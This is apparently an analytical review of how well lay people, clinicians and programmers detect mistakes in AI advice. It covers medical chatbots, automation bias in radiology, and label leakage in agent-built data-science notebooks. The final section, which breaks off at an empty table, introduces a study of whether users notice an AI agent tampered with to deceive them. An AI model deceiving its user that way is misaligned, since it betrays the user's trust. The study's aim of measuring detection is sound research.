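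| Lay ratings | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (out of 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than doctors' answers on everything in the table except willingness to follow the advice. They also did better than inaccurate AI answers on every measure, but none of those differences was significant.

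If "valid" means "right", these figures give an error detection rate of 13% and a false alarm rate of 5% in the simple model of perceived accuracy. The gap is 8 percentage points, the same as for the hypothetical lay person, so these people's impression of an AI would hardly change as the AI improved.

The doctors' answers were sometimes hard to follow, and lay people said they understood them less well. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no, explained that a collapsed lung is the usual cause, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The doctor's reply is much more useful, but someone who doesn't know what causes the problem could easily prefer GPT-3's short, polite one.

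Six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source of each, and found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or how definite the advice was. Three of the original four physicians, who knew the source, rated the AI answers lower on all three. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* summarises the study as showing that both experts and non-experts found AI answers more thorough and accurate than doctors'. The results don't support this for physicians, who rated AI answers more favourably when they didn't know the source, but no higher than doctors' answers.

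This bias also affects the lay results, because the physicians who classed the AI answers as accurate or inaccurate knew that an AI had written them. If they were too harsh, lay people were right to accept some answers classed as inaccurate. The inaccurate class also included answers that most of the physicians had marked only "maybe", meaning that the advice was debatable or depended on the situation.

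The stated source also affected lay people's ratings. In the third experiment, they rated accurate AI answers 4.55 out of 5 for trustworthiness when the answers were labelled as written by a doctor, and 4.10 when they were labelled as written by AI. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* similarly found that empathy ratings were highest for chatbot answers that people believed a physician had written.

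### When patients and physicians agree

In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, patients and physicians rated answers about inflammatory bowel disease from doctors and ChatGPT. Physicians thought the doctors' answers were more accurate, while patients thought ChatGPT's were slightly more accurate. This is roughly what we would expect if training helps people notice errors. But neither group saw a difference in overall quality, and both thought ChatGPT's answers were more complete. Patients found the doctors' answers more empathetic, while physicians saw no difference.

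Patients can also be wary of a chatbot's answers. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a patient panel read chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. The panel trusted the chatbot about as much as physicians for general education. For medical decisions, it rated 49% of the chatbot's replies as slightly trustworthy or not trustworthy, compared with 7% of the physicians'. It also found the chatbot's replies about decisions much less complete. Patients may be able to notice this without medical training, for example when a reply doesn't address the question.

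Experts sometimes strongly prefer AI answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a meta-analysis, describes work by Ayers and colleagues in which evaluators rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of physicians'. Shekar and colleagues point out that those evaluators were experts. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, AI replies scored about one standard deviation higher for empathy, and the advantage appeared with patients, clinicians and other raters.

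The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that answers rated as more empathetic sometimes agreed less with scientific consensus and had more potential for harm.

### Lay people using a chatbot themselves

When people rate a finished answer, someone else has already asked the question. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process, including the asking, with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read up to two of ten written scenarios and imagined being ill at home. They had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines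 and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

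Some of the loss occurred because the models received incomplete information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later.

In a scenario based on a bleed around the brain, two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one of them to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would know to ask about this, and a better chatbot would have asked too, but a lay person may not realise that it matters.

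People also failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants' final answers averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selection was only slightly better than picking at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". But one held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it, and some steered the conversation back after the model made a mistake.

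Users of GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though GPT-4o hadn't improved their results. Users of the other two models showed no such difference. Willingness to recommend a tool is close to a belief about what it can do, so the GPT-4o finding suggests that people can think better of a chatbot after using it than their results justify.

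### Why a model's test score says little about its users

The writer of a medical exam question has already decided which facts matter and stated them clearly. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and such a question the "preformulation gap". Doctors normally close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. If doctors do so much of their work in the conversation, a test that starts with a complete description leaves out much of what they do.

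The score also stops at the model's answer, before the user has decided what to do with it. A rough calculation with the Oxford figures separates the two problems:

share of users who name a relevant condition ≈ share of conversations that mention one × share of users who then keep it

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but less than 34.5% of users' final answers included one, so users must have kept it at most half the time. If a better model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, and users kept it as often as before, they would still name one only about half the time.

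The scoring exaggerates this gap somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so participants could have roughly doubled their score by copying every suggestion, without understanding their situation any better. But long lists gave no advantage in choosing the level of care, and people using GPT-4o or Command R+ still did worse at that than the same model alone.

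Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but in several scenarios where a model scored above 80%, fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did. The simulated results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

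All three models date from 2024. Newer ones know more medicine and may be better at asking for missing symptoms, which would help with the first problem. They could help with the second by giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities, though a wrong recommendation would then be more dangerous.

A doctor using the same chatbot could give it a fuller history and would be more likely to recognise the right suggestion. The doctor and the patient might form different opinions of the chatbot partly because it gave them different answers. The Oxford trial had no group of doctors to test this. Doctors do not always gain much from AI advice either.

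### Comparing lay and medical judgement

In the three main studies, lay people diagnosed a photograph with an AI's help, rated a finished answer, or described an illness to a chatbot. In each, they had trouble telling good advice from bad. The studies also have different weaknesses. The skin experiment used explanations that could not express doubt, Shekar and colleagues defined inaccurate answers loosely, and the Oxford scoring favoured long lists. All three studies are unlikely to have produced the same result by accident.

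There is much less evidence that physicians are good at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the skin experiment, their accuracy was already low, so it could not fall much. The physicians who rated answers without knowing the source were comparing AI with doctors, not testing whether they could spot errors. The comparison with medical students and the ratings of bowel disease answers both suggest that training helps, but the differences were modest. Any advantage is probably greatest in judging accuracy, since patients can often tell for themselves whether an answer is clear, kind or complete enough to be useful.

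## Does clinical experience protect against wrong AI advice?

More experienced clinicians seem better at resisting wrong advice from an AI, but even the most experienced often follow it. Researchers test this by planting errors in the advice and comparing people at different stages of a medical career. The same experiments also show how often clinicians reject correct advice, a mistake that does more harm as AI systems improve.

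### Planted errors in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a category from BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying what a breast image shows. The category guides the next step in a patient's care. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

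| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study. They got more than twice as many of the misleading cases right as the inexperienced group did, but their accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points. There were only five of them, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the radiologists would have been without AI. If the 12 images with misleading suggestions were harder than the rest, part of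 the drop was not caused by the AI.

All three groups also rejected correct suggestions about a fifth of the time, choosing a different category instead. Experience made almost no difference (20% for the least experienced, 18% for the most). Some of these rejections may be ordinary disagreement about where one category ends and the next begins.

An AI that makes no mistakes in ten cases and then errs in 30% of the next 40 is unusually misleading. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a source of hypotheses, and concludes that the evidence doesn't show how large or lasting the harm is. His review also describes a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. They must have seen some wrong suggestions too, but the system helped overall.

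Experience helped more in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

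Dratsch and colleagues found a similar result when the AI suggested too high a category, which made the image look more worrying than it was. Inexperienced radiologists had an average bias score of 4.0 on these images, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 for the other groups. An experienced reader can examine a false alarm and dismiss it, but when an AI misses a cancer, nothing draws the reader's eye to it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers also looked at those images less.

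### How two kinds of error change with years of practice

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested 259 Swedish medical students and primary care physicians on diagnosing ear infections in children. Participants saw 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and chose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, with probabilities from an invented AI that was wrong about three of the 21. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

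Since everyone had answered twice, the researchers could see who had changed their mind and in which direction. They used two ratios, which their counts show to be:

automation bias ratio = right diagnoses abandoned / right diagnoses kept, when the AI was wrong

harmful aversion ratio = wrong diagnoses kept / wrong diagnoses corrected, when the AI was right

Across all participants, the first was 174/148, or about 1.2, and the second was 746/784, or about 0.95. A ratio r is easier to interpret as a share, r/(1 + r):

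| | Students | Up to 5 years | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias ratio | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Right diagnoses abandoned when the AI was wrong | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| Harmful aversion ratio | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Wrong diagnoses kept when the AI was right | 52% | 50% | 43% | 40% |

Both ratios fell with experience. The most experienced physicians were better at keeping a correct diagnosis and more willing to give up a wrong one. This suggests that experience didn't simply make doctors stubborn, which should have raised the second ratio.

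On the three photographs where the AI was wrong, the most experienced physicians' accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, from 56% to 36%, while the students' fell by 18, from 35% to 17%. Hedman and colleagues say that incorrect suggestions did not mislead these physicians, because their automation bias ratio was below 1. But their ratio of 0.9 only means that they kept slightly more right diagnoses than they abandoned. They abandoned a smaller share of their right answers than the students did, but their accuracy fell by more points because they had more right answers to begin with.

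These figures rest on just three photographs, which participants found hard even without the AI. Some people would also have changed their answers whatever the AI suggested, simply from looking at an ambiguous picture twice. When a participant's first diagnosis was right and the AI agreed with it, they still switched to a wrong one 9% of the time (284 of 3,132). Such changes are probably more common when the picture is hard.

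### Students and trainees

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 radiography students with 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each participant judged up to three examinations of the arm or hand, first alone, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's verdict and its confidence. The AI was a real system that had done well in the laboratory, but it was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

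Wrong advice lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the radiographers' by 4.3. Correct advice raised the students' accuracy by 13.0 points and the radiographers' by 14.7. The radiographers changed their minds less often after seeing the AI's verdict (19% of the time, compared with 33% for the students) but gained at least as much from correct advice, which suggests that they were better at judging when to change their minds.

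But the evidence for this is thin. The radiographers made only 39 final decisions on examinations where the AI was wrong. Rainey and colleagues averaged accuracy across examinations. If we count every decision equally instead, the gap between the groups is much smaller, with students losing 6.4 points and radiographers 4.1. Differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, and many participants judged the X-rays on their phones.

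Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found a sharper contrast in a smaller study. Their software reads notes about a child, highlights behaviour relevant to autism and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each judged two real cases with the software and two without. When the software's suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians got four of six decisions right, while trainees got none of four right. When the suggestion was right, trainees got 11 of 16 decisions right and trained clinicians got nine of 16.

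Leroy and colleagues interpret this as scepticism that protects trained clinicians from bad advice but sometimes makes them dismiss good advice. That may be true, but six of the ten decisions with wrong advice concerned one child, whose notes still contained a sentence saying the child had autism. Trained clinicians judged this child correctly in two of four decisions with the software and in neither of two without it. Participants also saw the software's suggestion before making any decision, so a trained clinician who got a case wrong may have rejected the advice or may already have found the notes unconvincing.

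Trainees may also resist an AI error at one stage of a case and accept it at the next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents categorised breast images and recommended what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases where the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the residents still chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed their recommendation to follow the AI, an effect that recording only the category would have missed.

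### Why experts sometimes reject correct advice

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, had 22 endoscopists look for early cancer and precancerous changes in videos of the condition, with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. The paper classes four of them as experts. The other 18 were also experienced. Those who answered a survey had practised for ten years on average, compared with 15 for the experts.

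Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right decision to a wrong one although the AI was right, and they suggest algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, as a possible reason. Their counts allow a closer look:

| Change of decision | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, wrong decision corrected | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
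| AI right, right decision abandoned | 5 of 183 (3%) | 6 of 457 (1%) |
| AI wrong, right decision abandoned | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |

The finding about experts depends on five decisions. It compares those five with the 16 that experts corrected, and six non-expert decisions with the 70 that non-experts corrected. A standard chi-squared test on these four numbers gives the paper's p-value of 0.042. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.056, just above the usual threshold for significance. Both tests treat every decision as independent, although each endoscopist made dozens. The paper may also understate the number of experts. The 1,034 decisions average 47 for each of 22 people, and at that rate six people would have made the 282 expert decisions.

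Aversion also doesn't explain these five cases well. An expert who distrusted the AI and ignored it would have kept their own correct decision, but in these cases the expert abandoned a correct answer that the AI had also given. A few may have wanted to contradict the AI, but there are simpler possibilities. They may have noticed something misleading on a second viewing, as probably happened with some of the eardrum photographs. The display may also have confused them, since the AI's markings flickered in some videos and some endoscopists found parts of the display, such as its traffic lights and bars, hard to understand.

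Aversion fits the first row of the table better. When experts were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their wrong decision 72% of the time, compared with 62% for non-experts. This difference could be due to chance, but endoscopists overall clearly relied too little on the AI. In about 15% of all decisions, an endoscopist kept a wrong answer despite correct AI advice. In interviews, many couldn't give a specific reason for disregarding the AI and said it "did not feel right".

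Experts were no better protected against wrong advice than non-experts. Both groups abandoned a correct decision in a little under 30% of the cases where the AI was wrong, though for the experts this was five cases out of 18. With the AI's help, experts were right 74% of the time and non-experts 75%, while the AI alone was right 85% of the time.

Roser and colleagues say that blindly trusting the AI would have led to correct assessments in around 16% more cases, but their counts suggest a net gain of about 11 percentage points. If endoscopists had always agreed with the AI, they would have gained 165 correct decisions but lost 55 where they had been right and the AI was wrong, a net gain of 110 out of 1,034. This is still more than the six points they gained by using their judgement about when to follow the AI.

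### Does experience predict who benefits from AI?

A larger study found no such relationship. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed the work of 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, with and without AI. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference value. With AI, the average error fell by up to 1.4 points for some radiologists and rose by up to 1.3 for others.

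Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and past use of AI tools all failed to predict which radiologists would improve. When the researchers combined all three into one prediction, the radiologists predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09 points and the others by 0.07. More accurate AI predictions did help more, both overall and for half of the individual abnormalities.

Yu and colleagues also show how researchers can wrongly conclude that weaker radiologists gain most. A radiologist who misjudges an X-ray through bad luck will probably do better on it the next time, with or without AI, and a careless analyst would credit the AI with the improvement. Weaker performance strongly predicted greater benefit when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases.

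Several reviews report larger gains from AI assistance for less experienced readers. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* found this in studies that included trainees, junior doctors and emergency physicians. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found it in several papers, but many of their experience groups contained only one reader. For lung nodules, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* reports that sensitivity improved by 17.4 percentage points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. According to the review, these figures should not be compared, because the senior figure comes from a single study and researchers defined "junior" differently.

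These results may be compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, who studied only radiologists. Learning to read X-rays could make a large difference to how much someone needs an AI, while further years of practice make little. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, similarly found that radiologists' errors did not differ significantly with their experience of mammography or AI.

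Overall benefit is also different from resistance to wrong advice. An experienced radiologist may reject more of the AI's errors than a novice but learn less from its correct answers, so both could have the same average improvement. The chest X-ray study therefore doesn't contradict the experiments with planted errors.

### What resistance costs when the AI is better

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that coordinates several AI agents that debate a diagnosis. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test, in which the system starts with a brief case summary and must ask questions and order medical tests until it is ready to give a diagnosis. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case record and makes up a realistic result if the record doesn't contain one. Another program, the judge, scores the final diagnosis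 from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or 5 as correct.

On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). On cases from American emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. Lack of experience probably doesn't explain the gap. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, which covers an earlier version of the system, gives an average of 20% for 21 physicians with five to 20 years of practice.

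The study compared physicians with the AI and did not test how they would use its advice, but a rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a physician who is right 36% of the time sees the suggestions of an AI that is right 83% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases:

- the AI is right and the physician wrong in 0.83 × 0.64, or about 53
- the AI is wrong and the physician right in 0.17 × 0.36, or about 6

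A physician who always ignored the AI would avoid six errors that following it would have caused, but would miss 53 chances to correct their own. The AI and the physician probably get the same hard cases wrong more often than this assumes. That would change both numbers but not the 47-case difference between them, which always equals the number of cases the AI gets right minus the number the physician gets right.

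Suppose instead that the physician behaved like the most experienced group in the ear study, accepting 60% of good corrections and keeping 53% of right answers when the AI was wrong. They would be right in about 65 of the 100 cases. Resisting every wrong suggestion would raise this only to 68, while accepting 90% of good corrections would raise it to 81. In Rainey and colleagues' study, the qualified radiographers were right about 57% of the time on their own, and so was their AI, so ignoring it would not have lowered their accuracy on average.

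The physicians in Microsoft's study were generalists. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the comparison left out the specialists and teams who would normally handle such hard cases. A specialist who was right 80% of the time would have much less to gain by deferring to the AI. The cases were also simulations, and as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, the results are not yet evidence about patient outcomes.

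In at least one randomised trial, physicians did not benefit from access to an AI that outperformed them. According to Sánchez, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected good advice, or may not have prompted the model well enough to get its best answer.

Accepting more of an AI's advice could also weaken the skill needed to recognise its errors. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so another change over the same period may explain the drop.

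### From reliance to capability beliefs

These experiments mainly measure how much clinicians rely on AI, so we can only infer what they believe about its capability. A radiologist who follows a suggestion may think highly of the AI or doubt their own reading. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents said they changed the category because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, while others said it had pointed out something they had missed. A resident can notice an overlooked finding without holding any particular belief about the AI's general ability.

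Rainey and colleagues asked about trust on a scale from 0 to 5. Students' trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4, and qualified radiographers' trust fell from 3.9 to 3.2. The drop was the same in both groups, although the students changed their minds much more often. Both groups had seen a poor system's advice on only a few examinations, without learning the right answers, so it is hard to say whether they had noticed its errors or had expected something more impressive.

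In the study of Barrett's oesophagus, experts rated the AI easier to use than non-experts did (86 versus 74 out of 100), although they corrected a smaller share of their mistakes with it. Of the 16 endoscopists who answered the survey, 14 would recommend AI for inexperienced colleagues but only nine for Barrett's experts. They apparently thought of it as help for people who knew less, even though the experts in the study would have been right more often if they had always followed it.

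## Do skilled programmers catch more of an AI's mistakes?

Unlike radiologists, programmers can check an AI's work by running the code. If the program crashes or prints nonsense, even a novice can see that something is wrong. But code can run smoothly and still be wrong. Skilled programmers seem to understand an AI's code better than novices do, but there is little evidence that they catch many more of its hidden errors.

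### Errors that survive a test

A test shows whether a program gives the right result for the inputs someone thought to try. Suppose an AI writes a login page, and a programmer confirms that it accepts a correct password and rejects a wrong one. An attacker might still get in by typing part of a database command into the password box. Someone who has never heard of this weakness, called an injection flaw, is unlikely to test for it. A poorly designed program can also pass every test. If the AI copies the same tax calculation into ten places, the program works until the tax rate changes and someone updates only nine of them.

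The error detection rate, h, therefore has two parts. Suppose that everyone runs the code, that a share s of its errors then become obvious, and that a person recognises a share k of the rest:

h = s + (1 − s)k

In a hypothetical example, an expert recognises 50% of the errors that running the code doesn't reveal, and a novice recognises 5%. If running the code reveals 80% of all errors, the expert catches 90% in total and the novice 81%, so they would form similar opinions of the AI. If running it reveals only 20%, the expert catches 60% and the novice 24%. Newer coding agents, AI systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own, can run their code and fix crashes before the user sees them. This improves the code, but a larger share of the remaining errors are the kind that only an expert would find.

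### Security flaws

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes two early studies of the security of code written with AI assistants. Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, write code in situations where security mistakes are common, and roughly 40% of the results were exploitable. Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The 40% figure comes from a much weaker generation of models, but the second study's finding may be less outdated.

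Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched them do security-related coding tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the engineers mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, although some had just described the relevant risks in the interview. They tended to leave security until they reviewed the code, when they were also under time pressure. The interview probably made them more alert to security than usual, so they may be even less likely to mention it in their everyday work.

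The engineers fell into three groups, according to whether they had started their careers before AI assistants, adopted them in mid-career or always worked with them. An engineer's group did not reliably predict how well they handled security. With only 15 people, the study could have missed anything but a very large difference. When someone entered the profession is also a poor measure of what they know about security. Bappy and colleagues do report that results depended heavily on the engineers' own knowledge and prompting habits, because the AI didn't add security precautions by default. Knowledge may therefore help, even if years of experience are a poor predictor of who has it.

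Programmers also have to remember what they know at the right time. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers frequently trusted insecure suggestions, such as hashing with the outdated MD5 method. Security prompts and guidelines reduced the amount of insecure code they used. Some developers may have already known the suggestions were insecure and needed a reminder, while others may have learned it from the guidelines.

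### How people check an AI's code

A survey of scientists found little sign that more experienced programmers check an AI's code more thoroughly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts from researchers who write code for their work, mostly at American universities. Each person described one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. The respondents had a median of six years' programming experience.

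About 53% said they had run the code, 23% said they had inspected its output and 19% said they had read the code. Only 2.8% mentioned automated tests and 2.0% mentioned a review by a colleague, the two safeguards that professional software teams use to catch what one person misses. People's experience was unrelated to the number of checks they mentioned (a correlation of −0.03) and to their use of each of the five most common checks. People reported only what they remembered and thought worth mentioning, so an experienced programmer may have read the code more carefully without saying so. "I ran it" could also describe either a quick look for crashes or a careful comparison with a known answer.

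The researchers rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that they could do the task alone and that the AI could do it. Their confidence in themselves did rise with experience (a correlation of 0.28), while their confidence in the AI stayed flat (−0.01). As a result, people with less than about four years' experience tended to rate the AI above themselves, and those with more tended to do the reverse. But everyone was describing a task they had chosen to use AI for, so the ratings leave out tasks where they expected it to fail.

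Participants' confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in themselves (0.30) and in the AI (0.33). People were most confident about charts, which one respondent called "literally visually validated". A chart can look right and still plot the wrong numbers, and a scientist who knows what the data should look like is more likely to notice than a programmer who doesn't. Knowing the science may therefore be as useful in this kind of work as knowing how to code.

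### Twenty professionals, one task

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave the same task and the same AI agent to 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company. They classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on self-reported experience and confidence in data science. The experts were the study's five data scientists, two product managers and one software engineer.

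The task came from a real hiring assessment for data scientists. Participants had 30 minutes to use GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They had to produce a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, so they had to find a reasonable substitute.

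When the researchers just gave the agent the instructions, it made a mistake called label leakage. It made up a rule for who counted as having left, then trained a model to predict this from the same information it had used in the rule. For example, it might count everyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as having left, then use hours and meetings to predict who leaves. The model would score very well because it had learned the rule, but the company couldn't use it to predict who will really leave. The code runs without errors and reports an accuracy of about 90% or more. A novice might be impressed by that number, but it should make an expert suspicious.

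The researchers graded the notebooks for completeness and for validity, meaning whether the analysis made sense. They also asked participants afterwards about the data and the model they had built.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and gave example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity score | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain what information their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
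| Models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Expertise helped most with understanding and made much less difference to whether the model had the hidden flaw, label leakage. Of the 15 notebooks with a trained model, 11 contained leakage, and none of the people who submitted those 11 noticed it. One more flawed notebook from an expert would have put the experts' rate of leakage above the novices'. Only two participants, both data scientists, showed that they had recognised or deliberately avoided the problem. Two novices' models were also free of leakage, but neither novice showed any awareness of it, so they may have been lucky.

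The eight experts worked in very different ways. Four explored the data, steered the agent's choices and criticised its output. No novice did all three. These four experts scored 62% for validity but finished only 16% of the task on average. One of them understood everything the researchers asked about but completed only 12.5% of the notebook. Three other experts pasted in the instructions, let the agent do the work and reviewed it superficially, as many novices did. The eighth handed everything to several agents and ran out of time before he could look at the result. Three experts scored zero for understanding, and no novice scored above 60%.

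Across all participants, those who were more involved tended to complete less of the task (rank correlation −0.59) but understand the result better (0.73). One designer sent only two prompts, one with the instructions and one asking whether the prototype met the requirements. His notebook was 100% complete, but he scored zero for understanding. Another novice also reached 100%, after having agents criticise each other's work. Neither novice caught the label leakage, and neither did their agents.

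Ma and colleagues say in their abstract that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about completion. The nine people who reviewed the work superficially had an average validity score of 52%, ten points below the four who gave critical guidance. People who understood their work well averaged 62% and those who didn't averaged 51%, but the difference was not significant. The validity scores also leave out three people who had produced too little to grade. People who worked slowly avoided some errors only because they never reached the step where those errors occur, such as training a model.

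The time limit also matters, since job applicants had several days for the original assessment. With more time, the careful experts might have finished and the hasty ones might have checked. The researchers who graded the notebooks had data-science training, time and a list of what to look for, and they found the leakage, including in cases where the AI model helping them grade had missed it. Expertise may therefore help much more when someone has been told what to check.

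The participants also did two short exercises without AI, improving a flawed plan and evaluating a flawed notebook. Most noticed mistakes that were stated in the text. For example, 70% objected to leaving out employees who hadn't adopted the tool under study. Almost nobody noticed mistakes they could find only by comparing a claim with the evidence. One passage reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, then explained what a negative correlation would mean. None of the 20 participants noticed the problem. Reading every line, as some novices did with the agent's output, is not enough to find this kind of error.

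In this sample, participants with more expertise trusted AI more for data science and were more comfortable delegating to it (a correlation of 0.51). Only one of the eight experts fell into the low-trust group. People who trusted AI more were also more confident in their finished notebooks, but their notebooks were no better. Because the sample was 20 people from one company, Ma and colleagues present all of these findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

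### Do IT professionals notice a deceptive agent?

A larger study looked at whether people notice when someone has tampered with an AI agent so that it deceives its user. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, compared IT professionals with general users, most of whom were also well educated. A participant counted as noticing a problem if they answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked whether anything had seemed unusual. People saw one of three kinds of safety warning:

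| Warning | IT professionals who noticed | General users who noticed |
|---|---|---|
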